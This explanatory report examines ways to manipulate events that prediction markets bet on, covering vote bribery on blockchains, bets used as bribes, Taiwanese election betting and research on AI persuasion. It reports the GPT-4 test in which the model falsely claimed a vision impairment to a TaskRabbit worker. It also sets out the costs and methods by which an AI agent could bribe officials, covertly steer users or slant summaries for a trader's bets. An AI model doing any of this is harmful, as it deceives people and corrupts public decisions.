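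On 7 December 2026, a jury convicted Clase on all four counts (Tupikova, 2026, *Emmanuel Clase Convicted on All Four Pitch-Rigging Counts*). It convicted Ortiz of a money laundering conspiracy but acquitted him of the other three charges (Neumeister, 2026, *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy*). The prices for Ortiz's pitches therefore remain allegations.

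The gamblers could check each pitch by watching the game, but they still seem to have needed a broker. Prosecutors charged another man with linking the gamblers to the pitchers and passing on cash, as James (2026) reports in *Alleged Liaison Between Clase, Ortiz, Dominican Gambling Ring Indicted*.

Clase also did not fully control the result. One gambler often included a rigged pitch in a parlay. According to Defector's *Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz Indicted for Elaborate Pitch Rigging Scheme*, that part of the bet failed only once, when the batter swung at a pitch in the dirt.

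### Votes on a public blockchain

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online organisation that runs on a blockchain. It can have thousands of voters and no secret ballot. Members typically get one vote for each digital token they hold, and software may carry out the result automatically. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), cites an estimate that these organisations control more than $30 billion.

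When an account's votes are public, someone who buys its vote can check whether it voted as agreed. A program can also hold the bribe and release it only after the account casts the vote the buyer paid for, so neither side has to trust the other. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with a secret ballot, where a rational seller would take the money and vote as they pleased.

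Researchers have studied a scheme called a Dark DAO, which pays members of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) only if they vote as directed and hides who is taking part. They built a working prototype to show that the threat was realistic. In 2023 they did not consider it a current danger, because a few large token holders dominated most DAOs.

If voting power becomes more evenly spread, a buyer will have to bribe more people, but Austgen and colleagues argue that the total cost may fall. Someone with few tokens is unlikely to change the result and has little to lose from a bad one, so they may sell their vote cheaply. In an ordinary election, the difficulty of organising thousands of small bribes offsets this saving, but automatic payment removes much of that difficulty.

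Some attempts to give small holders more power could make bribery cheaper still. Under quadratic voting, a member's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so one person with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, while 10,000 people with one token each get 10,000 votes in total. Unless small holders start to care more about the result, the same bribe buys more influence.

Low turnout reduces the number of votes a buyer needs. In one example from the paper, the holders of half the tokens do not vote, and ordinary voters favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat it.

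Many DAOs also let members hand their votes to a delegate, who may control far more votes than their own tokens give them. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that a delegate could be cheap to bribe, because a harmful decision would cost them little as an investor. However, many delegates are publicly known and could lose their reputation, future income or even their freedom.

Token holders can already rent out their voting power for a fee, while keeping their tokens, on an open market called Paladin Lending. Feichtinger and colleagues found that it offered too little voting power for an attack that relied on it alone. They knew of no active Dark DAO in 2024, but Dark DAOs are designed to escape notice, so this is weak evidence that none existed.

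### AI agents that hire people

AI systems have already recruited people to do things for them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. The researchers used TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, on the model's behalf. The model asked a worker there for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

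In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its model Claude ran a small shop and could request paid help with physical tasks from staff at Andon Labs, a partner company. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands. The TaskRabbit test and the shop both show that an agent can get a person to do what it can't do itself, though neither involved paying anyone to change a decision.

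An AI agent would help most with the organisational work of vote buying. The Kuomintang needed 647 people in one township to make offers and hand out money. An agent could contact as many voters as they did, track every offer and pay each person directly, so no broker could keep the cash. It could also make different offers to different committee members and adjust those offers as the vote approached.

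Making a believable promise to pay is harder, because a voter has little reason to trust a stranger's software. A program that holds the money in advance could help where the vote is public. The Taiwanese brokers' personal ties also discouraged people from reporting them. An agent that sent the same offer to 14,000 strangers would not have that protection.

Like a human vote buyer, an AI agent cannot check how someone votes in a secret ballot, so it would gain most where a few people vote in public or many people vote on a blockchain. In a secret election, the buyer can avoid checking individual votes by making the payment depend on the published result, for example through a bet. Wu and Huang list such bets among the forms of vote buying in Taiwan.

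## Bets that work as bribes

Someone who has bet on a candidate has a financial reason to want that candidate to win. A sponsor can create that reason by giving voters contracts that pay if the sponsor's side wins, or by selling voters those contracts for far less than they are worth. The sponsor does not need to see anyone's ballot, and owes nothing if its side loses.

### A thousand dollars for a penny

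In a January 2008 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Prediction markets as bribery?*, the economist Tyler Cowen discussed a scheme that a reader named Harald had imagined. A rich supporter of a presidential candidate would sell bets on the candidate almost for free and pay out $100 million if the candidate won. Buyers would have a selfish reason to vote for the candidate, campaign and talk to their friends. In Cowen's version, a buyer pays a penny and receives $1,000 if the candidate wins.

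The obvious problem, Cowen saw, is that people who would never change their vote for $1,000 will want the contracts too. Committed supporters get paid for voting as they would have anyway. Opponents can buy a contract, vote against the candidate and collect if the candidate wins. Cowen suggested selling only to people who live in swing states, or who can show that they are independents or have never donated to a campaign.

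The $100 million would cover 100,000 of these contracts. If one buyer in ten switched sides because of the offer, the sponsor would pay $10,000 for each switched vote.

Voters may also doubt that a private sponsor will pay. The sponsor can avoid that problem by giving them contracts bought on an exchange, but then has to pay for the contracts whatever the outcome. A council member can also sell the contracts the same day and keep the cash however the vote goes.

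Trading can undo a financial stake in another way. *Trading and Voting* (Musto and Yilmaz, 2003) models an election between candidates who would redistribute wealth differently. In the model, if voters can trade freely on the result and redistribution leaves total wealth unchanged, wealth stops affecting how they vote.

### How much the stake is worth

A contract holder's own vote changes the payout only if it decides the outcome. Suppose a member of a nine-member committee holds a contract that pays $1,000 if a proposal passes, and the other eight vote as if each tossed a coin. Those eight split 4–4 in 70 of 256 equally likely combinations, or 27% of the time. Voting in favour therefore raises the contract's expected payout by about $273.

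| Other voters | How they vote | Chance of being pivotal | Value of a $1,000 contract as an incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Coin toss | 27% | $273 |
| 8 | Each 80% likely to vote in favour | 4.6% | $46 |
| 1,000 | Coin toss | 2.5% | $25 |
| 10 million | Coin toss | 0.025% | 25 cents |
| 10 million | Close race, uncertain forecast | 0.0002% | 0.2 cents |

The last row is more realistic than a coin toss because it assumes that forecasters expect a tie but could easily be wrong by two percentage points in either direction (one standard deviation). Most elections are less close, which makes the contract worth even less. Chakraborty and Das's model of voters who trade excludes large elections, because one person has so little effect on them.

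The incentive also weakens as the contracts persuade more of the committee, because each member can then expect the proposal to pass without their vote and collect the $1,000 anyway. Dal Bó's scheme avoids this by paying for the vote itself, but the buyer then has to see how each member voted.

These values are the right ones to compare with the personal drawbacks of casting a particular vote, such as a guilty conscience or lost support, but they understate the effect on a member who cares only about the result. If the stadium would leave a member $600 worse off, a contract that pays $1,000 if it goes ahead would turn that loss into a $400 gain. The member then has a reason to vote for the stadium, however small the chance that their vote will decide the outcome.

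Harald's scheme relied on buyers doing more than voting, and in a small contest their campaigning could matter a great deal. With 1,000 evenly split voters, a holder who won over ten opponents would raise the candidate's chance of winning by about 24 percentage points, adding $240 to the expected value of a $1,000 contract. In the realistic election of 10 million voters, winning over 1,000 opponents would add only about $2. Holders also benefit from one another's campaigning, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

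### Taiwan's underground pools

Taiwanese officials regard election betting as a serious threat. A chief prosecutor told the Taipei Times (2023) that local bookmakers collect bets and pass them to larger operators, whose odds can affect elections.

Police in Taiwan count some of these bets as vote buying because an operator can draw people to a candidate by offering favourable odds, as police station chief Liu Yin-kong explains in *Police crack down on vote betting*, a December 2019 news report reposted by the Taiwan Tati Cultural and Educational Foundation. Suppose the candidate has an even chance of winning. A fair bet of NT$10,000 (about $310) would return NT$20,000 after a win. If the operator pays NT$30,000 instead, the bettor gains NT$5,000 on average. Unlike a gift, the bet also puts the bettor's own money at risk, so they end up NT$30,000 better off if the candidate wins than if the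 candidate loses.

Prosecutors in Miaoli County argue that people attracted by the odds may change their vote or mobilise others, according to CNA's *Election Betting Pool on Prediction Platform; Miaoli Prosecutors Catch Bettor Using Crypto* (2026).

In four days of December 2019, Taiwanese police raided 24 betting operations and seized NT$36.88 million, about $1.2 million. They estimated that one ring in Taoyuan had taken NT$205 million in bets, the Taipei Times reported on the day of the January 2020 election. Just before the 2024 presidential election, betting accounted for 1,430 of the 3,287 election cases under investigation, more than any other offence. The authorities had seized a record NT$45.11 million across betting, bribery and other offences, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Before the local elections of November 2026, police had referred 154 people to prosecutors in 143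 betting cases, according to 報新聞's *選舉維安動員4萬6千警力 刑事局：地下賭盤移送143件* (2026).

Taiwanese law punishes a bettor much less severely than a vote buyer. Betting on an election, including a presidential one, carries up to six months in prison or a fine of up to NT$100,000, CoinDesk (2023) reported. International IDEA's *Is there a ban on vote buying?* lists a prison term of three to ten years for vote buying. But vote buying involves getting a voter to agree to vote a certain way or not to vote, and a bettor doesn't have to agree to anything.

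A man bet NT$1 million that Lai Ching-te would beat Ko Wen-je by more than 700,000 votes in Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. For this and a smaller bet in a chat group, the Taichung District Court sentenced him to five months in prison, which he could convert to a fine, plus a separate fine of NT$50,000.

Some pools look more like ordinary illegal gambling than bribery. Someone using bets to buy votes would expect to lose money on them, but one pool in Pingtung took a 5% commission on bets of at least NT$10,000, according to 三立新聞網's *琉球選舉賭盤案向上揪大組頭！4縣市長選舉成下注標的 他選前遭羈押* (2026). In Chiayi, prosecutors accused a ring that had taken NT$280,000 in bets of running the pool for profit, according to 王's *嘉檢破選舉賭盤！「1支1萬元」招攬下注 母子組頭交保、范姓主嫌聲押禁見* (2026). Both pools covered several mayoral or county races, and a bettor could vote in at most one of them.

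### The Polymarket prosecutions

Polymarket has no bookmaker to offer favourable odds. A sponsor could sell contracts there for less than they are worth, but traders anywhere could buy them, and automated traders would probably do so before most voters could.

Taiwan has pursued Polymarket's users anyway. In February 2026 a man in Hsinchu bet NT$227, about $7, that the Kuomintang would win the most mayoral and county posts. He confessed, and prosecutors granted him deferred prosecution, the Taipei Times reports. Taoyuan prosecutors did the same for four users of an overseas prediction platform who confessed and handed over their gains, according to 中央社's *虛擬幣下注地方選舉賭盤 桃檢查獲緩起訴4人* (2026).

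In October, prosecutors in Nantou detained an engineer who had bet about $560 on five election races while using software that made him appear to be in Japan. He was freed on bail of NT$50,000, about $1,560 (蕭, 2026, *境外下注台灣縣市長選舉 南投地檢署法辦賭客*). The same office had already obtained a court order blocking Polymarket's web address in Taiwan. A separate order that month blocked the websites of Kalshi and Coinbase (Tupikova, 2026, *Taiwan Blocks Kalshi and Coinbase Over Suspected Election Betting*).

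In November, police traced cryptocurrency payments to a Kaohsiung man who had bet about NT$3,000 on the mayoral race in New Taipei, at the other end of the island. *海外平台驚見新北市長選舉賭盤！高雄男VPN翻牆下注 警方逮人送辦* (張, 2026) reports that police were concerned because changing odds may affect how the public sees the race, which would influence other voters rather than the bettor. The reported accusations concern gambling, with no suggestion that a sponsor subsidised the bets or that anyone accused tried to sway a result.

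Officials have made much stronger claims about the underground pools. Liu said betting had affected results in one-on-one races. Hsing Tai-chao, then the prosecutor-general, said in 2023 that election gambling influences results more than cash handouts do. Hsing has also said that groups with an interest in an election's outcome finance the gambling, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

None of these reports estimates how many votes the pools changed. The authorities have counted cases, suspects and money, and those counts depend partly on how hard the police look and on rewards of up to NT$5 million for tips. Chen, Kao and Tang (2006), in *選舉賭盤之價格形成*, studied how election betting prices form and concluded that they predict results well, but that does not show whether the bets changed any votes.

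### Do people with a stake vote differently?

No published study seems to have given some voters a bet on an election and compared their turnout or votes with those of other people. In the closest experiment, *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) gave voters shares instead. Before Israel's 2015 election, they randomly assigned 1,036 Jewish Israeli voters to receive shares, or vouchers to buy them, worth about $50 or $100. Another 309 formed a control group. Peace initiatives tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so shareholders had a small financial reason to vote for parties that favoured such initiatives.

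The shares did change votes. Support for parties that wanted to restart the peace process was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the 25% in the control group. But the financial stake does not seem to have been the reason. About a third of the treatment group had to cash out just before the election, and the effect was at least as strong among them. Shares worth $50 also had almost as much effect as shares worth $100.

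Jha and Shayo conclude that following the market made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict and changed their views on peace. Effects on voting intentions were still present a year later. In their 2019 version, they also rule out a direct financial motive.

This is a null result for the mechanism a sponsor would rely on, but it is not decisive. The stakes were small, the shares were not bets on the election, and comparisons between subgroups may have missed a modest effect. If contracts work like these shares, they might lead holders to follow the issue more closely, and what holders learn could turn them against the sponsor.

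### What an AI agent could add

No AI agent is known to have given or sold contracts to the people deciding an event, but an agent that already trades would have contracts to give. Suppose it holds 100,000 contracts on the evenly balanced committee vote, worth 50 cents each, and gives 1,000 to each of the nine members. It gives up $4,500 worth and keeps 91,000 contracts. The gift pays for itself if it raises the chance of approval from 50% to 55%, leaving aside the risk of a penalty.

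An agent could also reduce the waste that Cowen identified. A human sponsor might have to offer the same contract to everyone in a swing state, but an agent could use public records to estimate who is undecided and offer it only to them. It could tailor its offers to many small groups, where each holder has a better chance of being pivotal.

Many small contests now have markets. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a report on betting on the US midterms, found trading on almost every congressional race. In 2024, 92% of the markets on these races were about who would win. In 2026 only 55% were, and the rest covered things like turnout, winning margins, endorsements and whether someone would run.

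A politician alone decides whether to endorse a candidate, so a contract that pays $1,000 for the endorsement gives them the full $1,000 as an incentive. But with only one person to persuade, the agent could just as easily promise cash. The contract's main advantage is that the exchange already holds the money, so the politician does not have to trust the agent to pay.

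## Persuading the people who decide

An AI agent that can talk a council member into voting its way doesn't have to give them money or contracts. Persuasion costs little, is usually legal, and doesn't require either side to keep a promise. Researchers have run large experiments on how far AI systems can move people's opinions. Most participants were paid volunteers in online surveys, and the AI systems followed researchers' instructions and had no bet on the result.

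### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100, discussed it with an AI model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among those who disagreed at the start, the effect was 15.2 points. For people who talked to GPT-4o, one of the models tested, 36–42% of the initial effect remained a month later.

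Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. Lin and colleagues ran experiments before three national elections and published the results in Nature in 2025. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

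The same researchers found their largest effects on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Chatbots moved opinions on it by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. An agent looking for a vote to influence would therefore do better with an obscure referendum than with a presidential race, if enough people were betting on the referendum.

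### AI against skilled people

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) compared AI with people who earned money by persuading. Participants took a ten-question quiz that paid them for correct answers. Those who took it alone got 70.2% right. Others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude, a drop about twice as large. Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank by about one percentage point with each question. Participants who confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments followed its advice less often afterwards.

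*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier comparisons of AI and human persuasion gave mixed results that depended heavily on the setting. Newer models have a clearer lead. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

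The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. An agent that emails a busy official may therefore have a smaller advantage than one that holds a long conversation.

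### What makes AI more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also measured how much each change to the AI added to its effect:

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies | 2.3 for open models, about 0.6 for commercial ones |
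| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |

Picking the best reply made a small open model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model, so restrictions on the leading companies' models wouldn't stop a determined operator.

The small effect of tailoring is surprising, given the amount of concern about AI exploiting personal data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, these experiments mostly tailored messages using people's demographics and stated opinions, and an agent might learn far more about an official from years of speeches and votes.

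Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Across the UK experiments, raters judged 81% of the AI's claims accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. An operator who asks only for persuasion could still end up spreading falsehoods.

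### Changed opinions and changed decisions

A trader who bets on a decision profits from what people do, so changing their survey answers helps only if it also changes their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website to sign.

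The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Concentrating on facts worked well for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies tested. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause, but it got more signatures from those who did. An agent that can't change an official's mind might therefore persuade sympathetic constituents to contact that official.

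AI can also persuade people to give away money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Lin and colleagues asked people how they intended to vote, but nobody checked how they actually voted. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the US chatbots seldom changed those intentions. According to a passage quoted in Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, one in 35 people who had said they would not vote for Trump switched to him, and one in 21 who had said they would not vote for Harris switched to her. No published experiment seems to have measured whether an AI changed a vote in a real election or an official's decision.

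### The cost of swinging a large election

Suppose forecasters expect a tie in an election with 10 million votes, and the standard deviation of the final margin is 3 percentage points. Moving the expected margin by 0.1 points raises one side's chance of winning from 50% to about 51.3%. This takes 5,000 switched votes, because each switch changes the margin by two votes.

If each conversation costs $1 and 2% succeed, the agent must spend $250,000 on 250,000 conversations. This adds only 1.3 cents to the expected value of a contract that pays $1 if it wins, so the trader needs about 19 million contracts to break even. At 50 cents each, those contracts would cost about $9.4 million, and the trader would still lose that money almost half the time.

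*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost $2.39 with participants from the survey website Prolific and $3.68 with unpaid participants recruited through ads on Meta's platforms. In the paper's experiment, a conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, which fell to about 5 points five weeks later. If a 5-point effect carried over to votes, each switched vote would cost $48 to $74.

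| Basis for the estimate | Cost per switched vote | Cost of 5,000 votes | Contracts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed 2% success at $1 each | $50 | $250,000 | 19 million |
| Prolific, 5-point effect | $48 | $240,000 | 18 million |
| Meta advertising, 5-point effect | $74 | $370,000 | 28 million |
| Reported Trump and Harris switching rates, at the measured conversation costs | $50–$129 | $251,000–$644,000 | 19–48 million |

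The last row is probably too optimistic, because some people might have switched without the conversation, and others may switch back before voting.

Few elections have enough trading for a position this large, and the House races that Crane and Strumpf studied came nowhere near it.

Finding enough people willing to talk would also be hard. When Chen and colleagues offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the offer to all 10 million voters would produce about 88,000 conversations and 4,400 switched votes, short of the 5,000 needed.

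Ordinary advertising might even be cheaper than a chatbot. Chen and colleagues put its cost at $100 per vote, assuming that an advert is only 1% as effective in real life as in an experiment. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed, and they chose it because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. At the median estimate of 14%, the cost would be about $7 per vote, and a trader would need only about 2.7 million contracts. They also assumed that the chatbot would be as effective in real life as in an experiment, which favours AI in the comparison.

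Their chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were paying attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models outperform standard campaign advertisements. Better models lower the cost per vote but don't make voters more willing to start a conversation.

### When one person is enough

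The calculation is very different when a single official makes the decision. If a conversation costs $3.68 and raises the chance of approval by one percentage point, a trader with 368 contracts breaks even, ignoring any penalty. The same applies to a contract on a software release date if one volunteer maintainer sets the date.

The closest evidence comes from the contest with the debaters. Of the participants who initially opposed the position they were assigned to discuss, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. But the participants were members of the public giving opinions on issues the debaters had picked as easy to argue. An official may have studied the question for months, faces consequences for the decision, and probably hears from both sides. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about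 the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0.

The agent's chances of swaying a board depend on how close the vote already is. Suppose two of the five council members support the stadium, and the agent has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of the others. It needs only one of them, so it has a 27% chance of success. If all five oppose the stadium, it needs to persuade three, and the chance falls below 1%.

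### Why the effects may be smaller in real life

People in these experiments agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people had not agreed to. They gave 3,160 US voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their position on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

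Over eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The smaller shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Four in ten users in the secret-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage discussion of the economy. Lack of exposure does not explain the whole gap, because the estimated effect on people who did see the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Perhaps a passing remark persuades less than a long discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

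This is strong evidence that a company couldn't quietly swing an election by changing its chatbot's instructions, but weaker evidence that an agent couldn't sway a council vote it has bet on. The agent can write directly to the members about a question they already have to decide, and it doesn't need them to keep using a product.

Rival messages could also reduce the effect. Traders on the other side of a contract can use persuasive agents too, and most experiments let participants hear only one side. People may also distrust the messenger. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. Officials might discount an argument if they knew its sender had bet on their vote, but the sender has little reason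 to tell them.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading matters less to a trader, who needs the effect to last only until the vote and can often choose when to send the message. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the effect was about three times as large among people who could have discussed basic income with the chatbot in the day before the final survey. The researchers did not assign that timing at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

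### Steering people who ask for a recommendation

An agent may have more influence over people who ask it to help them choose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, which displayed those books prominently, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than would have by picking at random. With an assistant that promoted them, 61.2% did.

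Most people did not notice the steering, and labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce its effect. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected it. These results look very different from those of Velez and colleagues, probably because the shoppers had asked for a recommendation and had little reason to resist it, since few people care as much about which free book they get as about a political opinion.

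A longer exchange may give an assistant more influence. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), assistants told to push users towards bad decisions succeeded in 15% of cases without a follow-up exchange, and in 36% when they could plan ahead and reply once more. But the users were also AI models, so these percentages may not apply to people.

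A council member might also ask an AI assistant to summarise 300 pages of evidence on the stadium or rank the competing bids. If the assistant's operator held contracts that pay out if the stadium is approved, the operator could profit from a summary that left out the strongest objections. Every sentence in the summary could be true, and the member would see no sign of the missing objections.

### The intention economy

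In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge argue that companies may come to sell this kind of influence. They suggest that a trade in people's intentions could follow the "attention economy", in which platforms sell advertisers access to people's attention. Conversational assistants would learn what someone plans to do, such as book a hotel or vote for a candidate. Companies could then sell that information, along with the chance to influence the plan before the person acts on it. Chaudhary and Penn warn about where the technology and its business incentives could lead, but they do not measure an existing trade in votes or official decisions.

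Prediction markets would let people trade on such information immediately. If a council member asked an assistant on Monday to draft a speech opposing the stadium, anyone with access to that request could bet against approval before Tuesday's vote. They could make money without influencing anyone. If they could also change the assistant's replies, they might bet on approval instead and have the assistant give the council member reasons to reconsider.

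## False information and tampered results

A trader can lie to the people making a decision, to other traders, or to whoever rules on the result. In the stadium example, a forged engineering report might persuade council members to vote for approval. A fake count of how members plan to vote might make other traders expect approval. Falsified meeting minutes might make the exchange pay out on an approval that never happened.

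| What the lie changes | How the trader profits | How long people must believe it |
|---|---|---|
| What deciders believe | The decision changes and the contract pays | Until they decide |
| What other traders believe | The price moves, and the trader sells for more or buys for less | Until the trader has finished trading |
| What the settlement source records | The contract pays for something that did not happen | Until settlement is final |

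None of these lies has to last long. If the forged report is discovered in July, the council may reverse its decision, but traders will probably already have their money. A lie told to other traders may only need to fool them for a few minutes.

A trader can even profit from a false rumour being exposed. Suppose a rumour that the mayor has dropped the stadium pushes the price of approval from 30 cents to 20. A trader who buys at 20 cents profits when the mayor denies the rumour and the price recovers.

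### George Santos's travel plans

The Santos case mentioned earlier involved lies to other traders about a decision that only Santos could make. The CFTC's order of 31 July 2026, as summarised in Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), describes these events:

1. From 12 to 22 February, Santos bought Yes contracts on his own attendance at the State of the Union address on 24 February.
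2. Early on 22 February, he asked his followers on X whether to wear a muted suit or a "bedazzled" one. The Yes price rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his Yes contracts at a profit.
3. On 23 February, he posted that his trip had become "a nightmare", and the Yes price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and it rose again. About 40 minutes after the video, he began buying No contracts.
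4. On the day of the address, he posted that he was watching it from an airport television. The No price rose, and he sold those contracts at a profit too.

Santos made money as prices moved in both directions, without waiting for settlement. The video let him buy No contracts for less, and they rose in value once the truth came out.

This was the CFTC's first manipulation case involving a prediction market. Akin explains that insider-trading law did not fit, because Santos could not misappropriate information about his own plans from himself. The agency instead relied on his misleading statements and his trading of a contract on an event he "controlled" (order quoted in Foley & Lardner, *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case*, 2026).

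The settlement required Santos to give up his $17,569.98 in profits, in addition to the $17,500 penalty and three-year trading ban mentioned earlier, according to Newsday. His lawyer said Santos had not meant to deceive anyone. Santos neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* (2026), so no court has tested the CFTC's theory.

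Kalshi later banned Santos for life and fined him $71,356, according to WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. For a trader with the same profits, that fine lowers the break-even chance of getting caught from about 50% to about 17%.

### Opinions and deception

Traders can generally publish sincere opinions about things they have bet on, but the June 2026 conviction of Andrew Left shows a limit to that freedom. Left, a short seller (someone who profits when a share price falls), published his views on companies whose shares he traded. The prosecution's case rested largely on what he told readers about his own trading, not on whether his opinions of the companies were wrong. Prosecutors said, for example, that he published price targets while planning to close his position long before the price could reach them.

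By analogy, a trader who has bet on the stadium can argue for it in public. It would be much riskier to claim to have no stake, or to promise to hold the contracts until the vote but sell them that afternoon. Left's case concerned shares, so it is only a rough guide to event contracts. But Macey and Enriques treat false information about event contracts as ordinary fraud too, and the Santos order was also based on misleading statements.

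### Fake polls

In July 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll on a hypothetical US Senate race in Michigan. It showed the musician Kid Rock beating Senator Debbie Stabenow 54% to 46% among people with a preference. The firm's website had appeared only eight days before the supposed interviews began, according to dates in Detroit Metro Times' *Analysis casts doubt on Kid Rock's Senate race lead*.

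Interlochen Public Radio's *Fake polls are a thing, so how can you tell the difference?* (2017) reports that Harry Enten of the news site FiveThirtyEight concluded that the poll was phony and probably meant to influence betting. Reporters at WXYZ, a local television station, tried to find out who was behind it. In *Fake polls can lead to fake news*, they say they were told by email that the poll was a Google survey, but the firm's website and Twitter account had disappeared. The betting motive is therefore only a plausible suspicion.

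A hoax in August 2026 gives a better idea of how much a fake poll can move prices. A firm called Median Strategies published invented polls on races in Los Angeles, Wisconsin and Nevada. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, shared the poll that put her about 12 points ahead.

*What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the price of a Bass victory on Kalshi rose from about 63 cents to 65 within 15 minutes. On Polymarket, about 20 accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the post. The fake number affected prices because somebody well known repeated it. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls attracted little attention and had no discernible effect on prices.

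A trader who bought 1,000 contracts at 63 cents and sold them at 65 would have made $20 before fees. A larger sale might have pushed the price back down, because the typical trade in the market that week was under $10.

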